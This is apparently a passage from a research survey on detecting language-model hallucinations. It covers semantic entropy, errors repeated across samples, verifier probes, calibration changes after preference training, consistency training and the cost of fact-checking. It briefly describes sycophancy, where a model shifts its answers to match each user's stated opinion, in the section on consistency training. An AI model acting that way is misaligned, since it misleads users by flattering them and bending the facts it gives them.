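A warning reduces hallucination only if it leads to action, such as withholding the answer, searching for evidence, or passing the question to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no flag. Kalai and colleagues tested a minimal version, in which the model abstains if two samples disagree.

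Lowering the entropy threshold catches more wrong answers but also withholds more right ones. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. A high threshold flags 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and a lower threshold flags 80% and 40%. A detector with an AUROC a little below 0.8 might achieve these rates. The last two columns show total scores, with 1 point added for each right answer and 1 or 3 points subtracted for each wrong one.

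| Answers withheld | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the rest | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% | 400 | −200 |
| Above the high threshold | 560 | 120 | 82% | 440 | 200 |
| Above the low threshold | 420 | 60 | 88% | 360 | 240 |

The high threshold is better when the penalty for an error equals the credit for a right answer, and the low threshold is better when the penalty is three times the credit. Accuracy keeps rising as the threshold falls, so a developer who chose the threshold by accuracy alone would withhold too many answers.

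Withholding the 320 flagged answers above the high threshold discards 140 right ones, which a human reviewer might save. The reviewer would find 180 errors among the 320, against about 96 in a random sample of the same size. Retrieval can also supply a fact that the model never learned. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends combining these steps in medicine, with semantic entropy as a safety gate, retrieval from approved sources, and refusal when those sources contain no evidence. The paper proposes this combination without testing it in a trial, and clinical questions often have more than one defensible answer.

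### When the grouping is wrong

Semantic entropy depends on a program correctly grouping answers that mean the same thing. For a test question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The program put these compatible answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty. It can also group answers that differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues found one case in which it treated "the brain" and "the central nervous system" as the same answer to the question of what encephalitis is an inflammation of.

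*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of six answers to which planet is third from the sun. Three mean Earth, two mean Saturn and one means Mars, so the entropy should be 1.01. Two-way entailment instead sorts them into five groups, which raises the entropy to 1.56. One reason is that "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but not the reverse.

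Longer answers make this worse, because each can include a detail that the others lack. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.83 with average answer length. If every answer is in its own group, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 for every question and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

A better test of equivalence can recover much of the lost accuracy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) kept the entropy calculation and replaced only that test, which raised the average AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset from 0.610 to 0.726. This gain is larger than the gap between semantic and plain entropy in the *Nature* study, so a reported AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing how the program grouped the answers.

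### Questions with several correct answers

Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, entropy can be high because a question has several correct answers. If a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, "camel" and "scorpion" are both right, and a model that knows $N$ such animals and names them equally often has an entropy of $\ln N$. With five animals, the entropy is 1.61, which is higher than for the split of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

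*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of matched questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. For example, a question that accepts several answers asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Human annotators checked every question. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy. The last column mixes vague questions with single-answer ones and counts any definite answer to a vague question as an error.

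| Model | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |

When questions had several correct answers, detection worsened most for the two strongest models. The study suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the answers and keep giving it, while a larger one has learned several and varies between them. If so, false alarms will become more common as models learn more.

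The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not provide token probabilities, so the researchers used simpler measures, such as the number of distinct meanings among the samples. They scored how well each measure identified answers to reject, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. For GPT-5.6, counting meanings scored 0.34 on single-answer questions and −0.03, slightly worse than random, on questions with several answers.

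*MAQA* (2024) found a lower AUROC on questions with several correct answers than on questions with only one. This was true even though its multi-answer questions usually ask for the complete list, so every sample should contain the same items.

Vague questions cause the opposite mistake. If a user asks who won the election without saying which one, the model should ask. The five models did so on at most 3.5% of vague questions. They usually picked one reading and answered it consistently, so their samples agreed more than those for ordinary wrong answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that measures of uncertainty work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones.

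One response is to find out why the samples differ. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes computing semantic entropy separately over paraphrases of the question, over different versions of the model, and over repeated samples from one version. If paraphrases alone change the answer, the question's wording is probably the cause. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that semantic uncertainty predicts errors better when combined with a signal of whether the question is ambiguous. However, its method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, which not every subject has.

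### Creative requests and advice

With creative requests, variety is often what the user wants, so differences between samples are not evidence of error. Ten poems about the sea would form ten groups and reach the maximum entropy of 2.30, although none states anything false. Summaries also vary legitimately, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that measures based on exact agreement are poorly suited to them. There is little direct evidence on how the newer measures behave on these tasks, and *Why Don't You Know?* lists summarisation and creative writing among the tasks its results may not cover.

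Advice mixes recommendations with factual claims. If a model is asked to plan three days in Rome, one sample may include a museum and another a day trip, and both plans can be good. A claim that the museum is open on Mondays, however, is either true or false. The claim-splitting procedure could in principle test that claim and ignore the choice of museum, but it would first have to separate facts from recommendations, which the biographies hardly required.

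Agreement between samples is also weak evidence that advice is good. A model trained to please raters may recommend the same cautious option every time, whether or not it suits the person who asked.

### False premises

A question can contain a false premise. Suppose a user asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, when he won only one. A model that accepts the premise has no real date to recall, so its samples may scatter and correctly trigger a warning. But if five of the ten samples reject the premise and five name the same year, the entropy is 0.69 even though half the samples are right. A system that withholds its answer at that entropy would also withhold a useful correction.

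The method fails completely when a false premise in the prompt supplies what the model needs for an answer. Suppose the user says that a marathon is 40 kilometres long and asks how long it takes at 10 kilometres an hour. The real distance is about 42.2 kilometres, but a model that accepts the user's figure will answer four hours every time. The entropy is then zero, so comparing samples doesn't reveal the mistake. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that models adopted an unsupported premise when they could use it to reach an answer, but not when it was equally plausible and of no use.

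How often this matters depends on the model. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of false presuppositions, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device, and it confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. It refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. Its confidence on factual questions was close to 100% whether it was right or wrong, so a warning based on confidence would have helped little. Neither study measured how much repeated samples disagreed, so neither shows how often disagreement would reveal that a model had accepted a false premise.

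### Mathematics and code

Mathematical problems with one numerical answer suit this method because two different numbers cannot both be right, and a program can compare them without judging their meaning. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.841 on the SVAMP word problems, compared with 0.835 for plain entropy. Grouping answers by meaning adds little when their wording hardly varies. On BioASQ, where wording varies more, the figures were 0.842 and 0.678.

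Code needs a different test of equivalence. Two correct programs can sort a list by different methods, and changing one character can make a working program fail. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave five models from OpenAI and Google 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL. The entailment model put nearly all the programs for a problem into one group, so semantic entropy was close to zero whether or not the code worked.

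They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether two programs would produce the same output for every valid input, and computed the entropy over the new groups. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models. The entailment column also includes a related measure that counts the groups.

| Language | Groups by entailment | Groups by program behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
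| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

The same idea therefore works for Python once the program compares the right property. It works less well for Java, perhaps because Java requires so much standard code that the samples vary less. The highest detection figure for SQL came from GPT-4o-mini, which solved only 21% of the problems. Good detection does not make a model that weak useful, and Bouchard and colleagues advise choosing a better one.

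No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same way. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) instead runs the programs on test inputs and groups programs that produce identical outputs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which analyses a program's behaviour for whole classes of inputs, to group them, and abstains when the entropy is above a threshold. Running code is more direct than asking a language model, but it requires a safe place to do so and inputs that expose the differences.

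An agent that writes code, runs it and continues from the result makes many such choices in a row. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on 15 combinations of model and long task. These measures predicted failure poorly in the middle of a task and became more informative only near the end, when an agent may already have changed a file or sent a message.

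## Errors that every sample repeats

Neither voting nor semantic entropy can catch a wrong answer that a model gives in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies these self-consistent errors in three steps.

1. The model answers the question at temperature zero. This is its main answer.
2. If the main answer is wrong, the model answers another 15 times at temperature 0.5.
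3. If all 15 samples mean the same as the main answer, the mistake is a self-consistent error. If even one differs, it is an inconsistent error.

The low temperature makes agreement more likely. Suppose an answer depends on a single token, and the model assigns 80% probability to a wrong date and 20% to another date. At temperature 1, the chance that all 15 samples give the wrong date is about 4%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong date's probability rises to 94%, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to about 40%. Sampling at a higher temperature would therefore expose some of the errors that this definition counts as self-consistent.

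### Larger models and repeated errors

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

This makes sampling worse at detecting errors in larger models. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of errors of that kind. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy reached 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Suppose a small model makes 80 inconsistent errors and 20 self-consistent ones. At those rates, its overall AUROC is 0.80. If a larger model makes half as many errors, 30 inconsistent and 20 self-consistent, the AUROC falls to 0.71.

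Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest it may be common misconceptions in the training text or biases that models pick up during supervised training. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the count of repeated errors, because a model that gave the true answer every time would be marked wrong each time. All nine models were instruction-tuned, so the comparison cannot show whether base models would follow the same pattern.

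### Detectors that do not compare samples

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. Each column uses the same number of wrong answers, so a shortage of training examples does not explain why the probes do worse in the second column.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
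| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC falls on these errors almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. It can drop below 0.5 because the samples vary for some right answers, which then have higher entropy than the errors. If the entropy were zero for every error and for 92% of the right answers, each pairing of an error with a zero-entropy right answer would be a tie and count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.46. The measured AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets.

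The other rows are more informative because their methods don't compare samples. Token probability probably fails for a related reason, since a model tends to assign a high probability to an answer it keeps repeating. The probes also had more trouble separating self-consistent errors from right answers. Their performance dropped more when they were trained on a different dataset than when they were trained on the same one, so these errors are especially hard to catch on a new subject.

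### Checking with a second model

Different models rarely repeat the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama is five times as large and probably knows more of the answers, so two models of equal ability may share more errors.

Tan and colleagues use this difference in a cross-model probe. A second model, called the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything. One probe reads the first model's activations and gives a suspicion score $s_M$, and another reads the verifier's activations and gives $s_V$. The combined score is

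$$(1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\, s_V$$

where the researchers choose the weight $\lambda$ on a separate set of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

The next table compares verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself reached 0.825.

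| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Even a small verifier helped a little. In this test, the verifier's size mattered more than its family. Choosing a large verifier instead of a small one added more than 0.03, while choosing one from another family added about 0.01. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the smaller model's own activations added nothing.

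The verifier needs only the text of the answer. An open model should therefore be able to check answers from a commercial model that returns only text, if someone has labelled enough of those answers as right or wrong to train the probe. The method still fails if both models learned the same misconception.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one at temperature 0 and five at 0.5.

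They then asked the same questions in a different setting. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, Alice questions Bob, another student preparing for a test that they only need to pass, and the prompt says it is better to guess than not to answer. When a model now gave a wrong answer, the researchers measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

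That percentage covers only errors on facts the model knew, in prompts designed to produce such errors, so it does not measure how common they are in ordinary use. The student prompt also describes Alice as smarter than Bob and says that most students get at most three of the four questions right, so a wrong answer from Bob partly fits the prompt. However, confident errors also occurred with the child's request, which includes no such details.

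The confident errors in the two settings overlapped more than chance would predict, so they were not just random noise. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was 19%, compared with 7% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Instruction tuning increased confidence in wrong answers. When a child asked the question, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

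Rewording the question can expose these errors, though it may not work for most self-consistent errors. All the samples in such a test come from the same misleading prompt, so they may all repeat the mistake it causes. But the model had answered the plain question correctly six times, so rewording the prompt to leave out the story about the child or the test would probably have exposed the error.

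### Why a base model's agreement tracks its accuracy

Sampling can warn of errors only if greater agreement among the answers means they are more likely to be right. To measure agreement, a program draws many answers to a question at temperature 1, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy exactly. For example, among questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers, that group should be right 70% of the time.

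*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains why text prediction should lead a model to give its most common answer about as often as that answer is right, although the training never groups answers by meaning. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, in various wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its share to 60% would reduce the average prediction loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training is likely to find such an easy improvement, so it should move the share towards 60%.

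The model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it writes the first word, roughly how often it would give each answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for a long calculation. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on predicted the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on learned this more easily.

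Semantic calibration would also limit self-consistent errors. If the largest group has a share of $p$, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, and 15 samples all fall into it with probability $p^{15}$. The chance of 15 matching wrong answers is therefore

$$(1-p)\,p^{15}$$

This reaches its maximum of 2.4% when $p$ is 15/16. A semantically calibrated model sampled at temperature 1 would therefore make such errors on at most 2.4% of a large set of questions, on average. A clearly higher rate would mean that agreement among the model's answers overstates its accuracy. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, so this limit does not apply directly to their counts.

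### How rewards break the match

A reward for right answers favours a model that always gives the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A calibrated model, which gives each answer in proportion to its chance, is right $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, so it earns more reward. Its samples all agree, even though the answer is wrong in four cases out of ten. The penalty for drift opposes this tendency but does not restore calibration.

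The results mostly fit this account. The researchers drew 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and larger ones were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, typically because their answers agreed with one another more often than they were correct.

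In one comparison of versions of the same Mistral model, the version trained only to imitate example answers was better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. Imitation is a form of text prediction, so the argument about prediction loss still applies to it, whereas DPO optimises something else.

Step-by-step reasoning also broke the match between an answer's share of the samples and its accuracy, often in the opposite direction. When base models reasoned through school-level word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share was much smaller than its accuracy. Voting still works well in that case, but a detector based on disagreement wrongly flags correct answers. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder competition problems.

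Agreement between samples can still help detect errors when it is poorly calibrated. If training raises agreement from 60% to 80% on hard questions and from 80% to 95% on easy ones, the hard questions still have lower agreement, and a developer can separate them by raising the threshold. This stops working when the samples agree completely on both.

### Fewer different answers after post-training

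*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often samples agree completely. For each of 200 TruthfulQA questions, a model gave ten answers at temperature 1, and a program grouped answers that had enough pairs of adjacent letters in common. The table shows the results for three model families at different stages of training.

| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
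| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, after post-training | 28.5% | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.3 |
| After imitation | 1.5% | 8.6 |
| After imitation and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.5 |
| After imitation | 0.0% | 9.0 |
| After imitation, DPO and rewards for checked answers (Tulu-3) | 0.5% | 9.3 |

The factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ in the exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how preference training could have this effect. Suppose a base model gives one date 60% of the time and another 40%, and raters choose the first date in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for both Zephyr and Tulu-3, this slight preference raises the first date's share to 92%. The chance that ten samples all give that date rises from 0.6% to 42%. These increases are the same whether or not the raters knew which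 date was right.

Actual training can stop well short of this solution, as it did for Tulu-3. Its developers used preference data from many subjects, corrected for a bias towards long answers, and later added rewards for checked answers. Zephyr and Tulu-3 also have different base models, so the comparison does not show which of these differences preserved the variety. The fall for Qwen3-14B is much larger, but no imitation-only version is available, so Liu could not separate the effects of preference training and imitation. The Mistral model had three single-group questions after imitation and eight after DPO.

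How often all the answers to a question fall into one group depends heavily on how the program groups them. On the same 200 questions, entailment models put all of Qwen3-14B's answers into one group 6% to 9% of the time, while comparing letter pairs did so 28.5% of the time. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, comparing letter pairs gave 1%. Two programs that compare numerical representations of meaning gave 78% and 92% on 50 of the questions, and 14% and 52% with a stricter cut-off. The two programs' counts of groups per question had a correlation of 0.03, so they hardly agreed on which questions produced varied answers.

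Response length also affects the rate, which fell from 32% to 8% on 50 questions when Liu let Qwen3-14B write up to 200 tokens instead of 40. Longer responses can differ more in wording, and a measure based on letters counts those differences as different answers. Post-training may also teach a model to phrase its replies more uniformly, which would reduce the number of groups without changing what the model claims.

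A rate from one such test is therefore a poor estimate of how often sampling will fail. Liu, an independent researcher working alone, tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to save memory. Still, other studies found effects in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the variety of outputs, and Shen and colleagues saw responses grow more alike throughout training.

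Liu also argues that this loss of variety explains why semantic entropy performed poorly on TruthfulQA, where its AUROC with entailment grouping was about 0.51. But entailment put all the responses in a single group on at most 9% of the questions, so complete agreement can't account for most of the failure. The test's focus on popular misconceptions may be part of the cause, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* excludes TruthfulQA from its theory because of that focus.

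Sampling at a higher temperature only partly solves this problem. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered Liu's single-group rate from 62% to 38% on 50 questions. The added variety comes from more random word choices, so it helps detect errors only if wrong answers vary more than right ones.

### Should training make models more consistent?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models to be more consistent across related prompts, not just across repeated samples. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. If a model changes its answer to suit each user's opinion, every reply can look reasonable alone, and the fault shows only when someone compares the replies.

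They therefore propose scoring answers to related prompts together. A function $\phi$ gives 0 if two answers fit together and −1 if they do not, and training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers to prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\lambda$ is now the weight on consistency. To reduce sycophancy, the two prompts could contain the same question with different opinions from the user. To make a model's factual claims coherent, they could contain statements that contradict each other, and the model would lose points for calling both true.

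This training needs no answer key, because checking whether two answers agree is easier than checking whether either is true. But since $\phi$ measures only agreement, it cannot distinguish a model that always gives the right date from one that always gives the same wrong date. The training could fix many of the errors that Simhi and colleagues found, because the model could already answer correctly and failed only in some settings. If a model repeats an error however the question is worded, though, its answers already get the maximum score, which is 0.

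Consistency training could also remove the disagreement between samples that warns of errors. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and training makes the model give that answer every time. The user then gets from one response the accuracy that used to require a vote over several. But the samples now agree on all 100 questions, so comparing them cannot reveal any of the 30 errors.

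Comparing a model's claims about different facts can reveal errors that every sample repeats. For example, if every sample states that a woman was born in 1950 and took her degree in 1962 at the age of 22, at least one of those figures is wrong. Finding out which still takes outside evidence or other facts that the model has right.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistent by giving cautious answers that never contradict anything, and that consistency may make it too rigid when context should change the answer. They suggest combining the consistency term with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the test. They argue for consistency training but report no new experiment, so the size of the benefit is an open question.

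Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) give a reason for caution from medicine in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on pairs of tasks in which a model first writes something and then judges or uses it. In one pair, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer and then answers the new question, and a consistent model picks that option.

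The researchers compared these consistency scores, which run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, with how often each model repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed, across 440 combinations of model and medical concept. Among models with the same accuracy on a medical exam, the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes. A score 0.2 higher went with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

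This is weak evidence against training for consistency. The study observed ten finished models that differ in many ways, and it did not train any of them to be more consistent. It also measured whether a model's judgement matches its own writing, not whether repeated samples agree. A model that approves whatever it reads could score well on some of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this habit from real consistency.

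Much of the association came from one of the 12 tests, in which the model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. The medical mistakes included similar omissions. Models' advice on how urgently a patient needed care was often broadly right but left out safety warnings or the signs that should send the patient to hospital. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning in its own work is unlikely to notice such omissions, so having it review its advice adds little protection.

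The association also appeared only when comparing different models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model made mistakes about it. A hospital that had already chosen a model could not use these scores to decide which of the model's answers a doctor should check.

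## What supervision and sampling cost, and cheaper signals from inside the model

For reward training, a developer pays for labels once, however many people then use the model, but must pay again when the model or the kind of question changes. Repeated sampling needs no labels, but it adds computation to every question.

Which method is cheaper therefore depends on how many questions people ask. Suppose the labels cost $330,000 and ten extra samples for each question cost one cent in total. After 33 million questions, sampling has cost as much as the labels. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly, but a hospital that asks 1,000 questions a day would take 90 years.

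### What a label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of human and AI raters, estimated that one human comparison of two summaries cost $0.67, based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's price at the time of $0.11 per 50 words. A label from GPT-4 cost $0.06. The human figure excludes the cost of training raters and the higher pay of experts. A textbook by Lambert gives 2026 prices of $1 or more for a human comparison, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and less than one cent for an AI label. At $1 to $10 per prompt, labelling the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost $33,000 to $330,000.

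A developer can avoid most of this expense by having people label only selected cases. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labelled the data first, people labelled a targeted 6% or 7% of it, and a reward model trained on the result relabelled the whole set. Models trained on these labels won more comparisons than models trained entirely on human labels. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen cases did not work as well. But win rates measure preference, so training on the cheaper labels may still reward errors that raters miss.

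Cheap labels for factual accuracy are harder to get. An AI rater without a search engine relies on what it learned in training, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that even the best models judge long answers unreliably because they hallucinate too. The rater therefore has to look things up, and the cost depends on how many claims the answer contains.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

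SAFE, a widely used checking program, splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. It then checks whether each claim is relevant. For each relevant claim, it writes and runs five search queries by default, then judges whether the results support the claim. An answer with 100 relevant claims therefore needs 500 searches.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the verdicts of three such programs with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims from biographies.

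| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FactScore takes few resources to run because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. When a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, FactScore rejected the claim because the director's name appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. Zhao and colleagues' program, BAFE, also starts with Wikipedia, but it runs one Google search for each claim that Wikipedia does not support. Its verdicts matched people's more often than SAFE's did, and it used far fewer searches than SAFE, whose repeated searches often returned the same results.

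Longer answers have more claims to check, and a larger share of those claims are false. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims were right at about 100 words, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has five times as many claims and almost nine times as many false ones. False claims also take more work to check with BAFE, because they usually go through both stages.

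Checking only the opening would save money but overstate accuracy, which declines later in the text. Zhao and colleagues traced most of the decline to the model running out of facts it knows well. When they put a false date in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, so early mistakes did not explain the decline.

Reinforcement learning multiplies this work, because the model writes new answers at every step. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that computing one reward with VeriScore, the checking program that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, took about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens. The program took 235 seconds when it checked the claims one at a time and 11 seconds when it checked them in parallel. A training step with 64 questions and eight answers to each would need about 17,000 searches and 172 million tokens.

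Developers can do part of the work before training. Binary RAR, for example, fetches its web pages in advance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports 20 hours of preparing checklists of facts and training reward models, after which each reward took about a fifth as long as with VeriScore run in parallel. Later training runs can reuse this preparation, though new questions would presumably need new checklists. *VeriFastScore* (2025) uses a single model to split a response into claims and check them in one pass, but it still runs a search for every sentence, and the paper describes the delay as a problem for RLHF. The model was also trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so it may repeat VeriScore's mistakes.

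### What ten samples cost

To compute semantic entropy with ten samples, a program generates ten answers and then groups them by meaning. If all ten mean the same, grouping takes nine comparisons. If all ten differ, the program compares each answer with all the earlier ones, which takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 9 = 45$ comparisons. Each comparison checks entailment in both directions, so the maximum is 90 one-way checks. With 20 samples, the maximum is 380.

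In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate that such methods take five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer, because they typically draw five to ten samples. A provider can generate the samples in parallel so that the user doesn't wait ten times as long, but it still pays for all of them.

Checking long text takes many more samples. The version from Farquhar and colleagues uses 18 short answers per claim, so it would need 1,170 to check an answer with 65 claims. A web search for each claim may then be cheaper, and it can also catch errors that every sample repeats.

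### Why a few samples make a model look too certain

Drawing fewer samples reduces computation, but a small sample usually misses some of the model's possible answers. Suppose a model gives one date 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The true entropy is 0.33. Two samples match 82% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise the estimate is 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.12. With ten samples the average is 0.27, which is still too low.

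The gap can be larger when there are many possible answers. If a model is equally likely to give any of 20 dates, the entropy of its answers is 3.00, but an estimate from ten samples cannot exceed 2.30.

The estimates are too low by more for some questions than for others, which can change the ranking of questions and therefore the AUROC. An equal error on every question would change neither. A very small sample also makes the score coarse. With two samples, counting answers can give only two values, so the program cannot rank questions with the same score.

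McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If $n$ samples fall into $k$ groups and $f_1$ of those groups contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is

$$\hat{K} = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

If ten samples fall into groups of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 by meaning, they show six meanings, and the formula gives an estimate of ten in total. When many meanings appear only once, more sampling would probably turn up new ones. Kalai and colleagues' estimate for birthdays rests on the same reasoning.

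The formula divides by zero when all ten answers differ, so McCabe and colleagues then switch to an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They use the estimated number of meanings to correct the entropy. To test this, they treated the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, the corrected estimate was closer to that value than the usual estimate was in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80, which is still substantial.

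### The same warning from fewer samples

A model's token probabilities contain information that counting answers ignores. If the model writes "3 July" and gave that wording a probability of 60%, then the meaning has a share of at least 60%, even if the program has drawn only one sample. In general, the share $p_c$ of a meaning $c$ satisfies

$$p_c \;\ge\; \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

where the sum covers the distinct answers with that meaning that the program has already seen.

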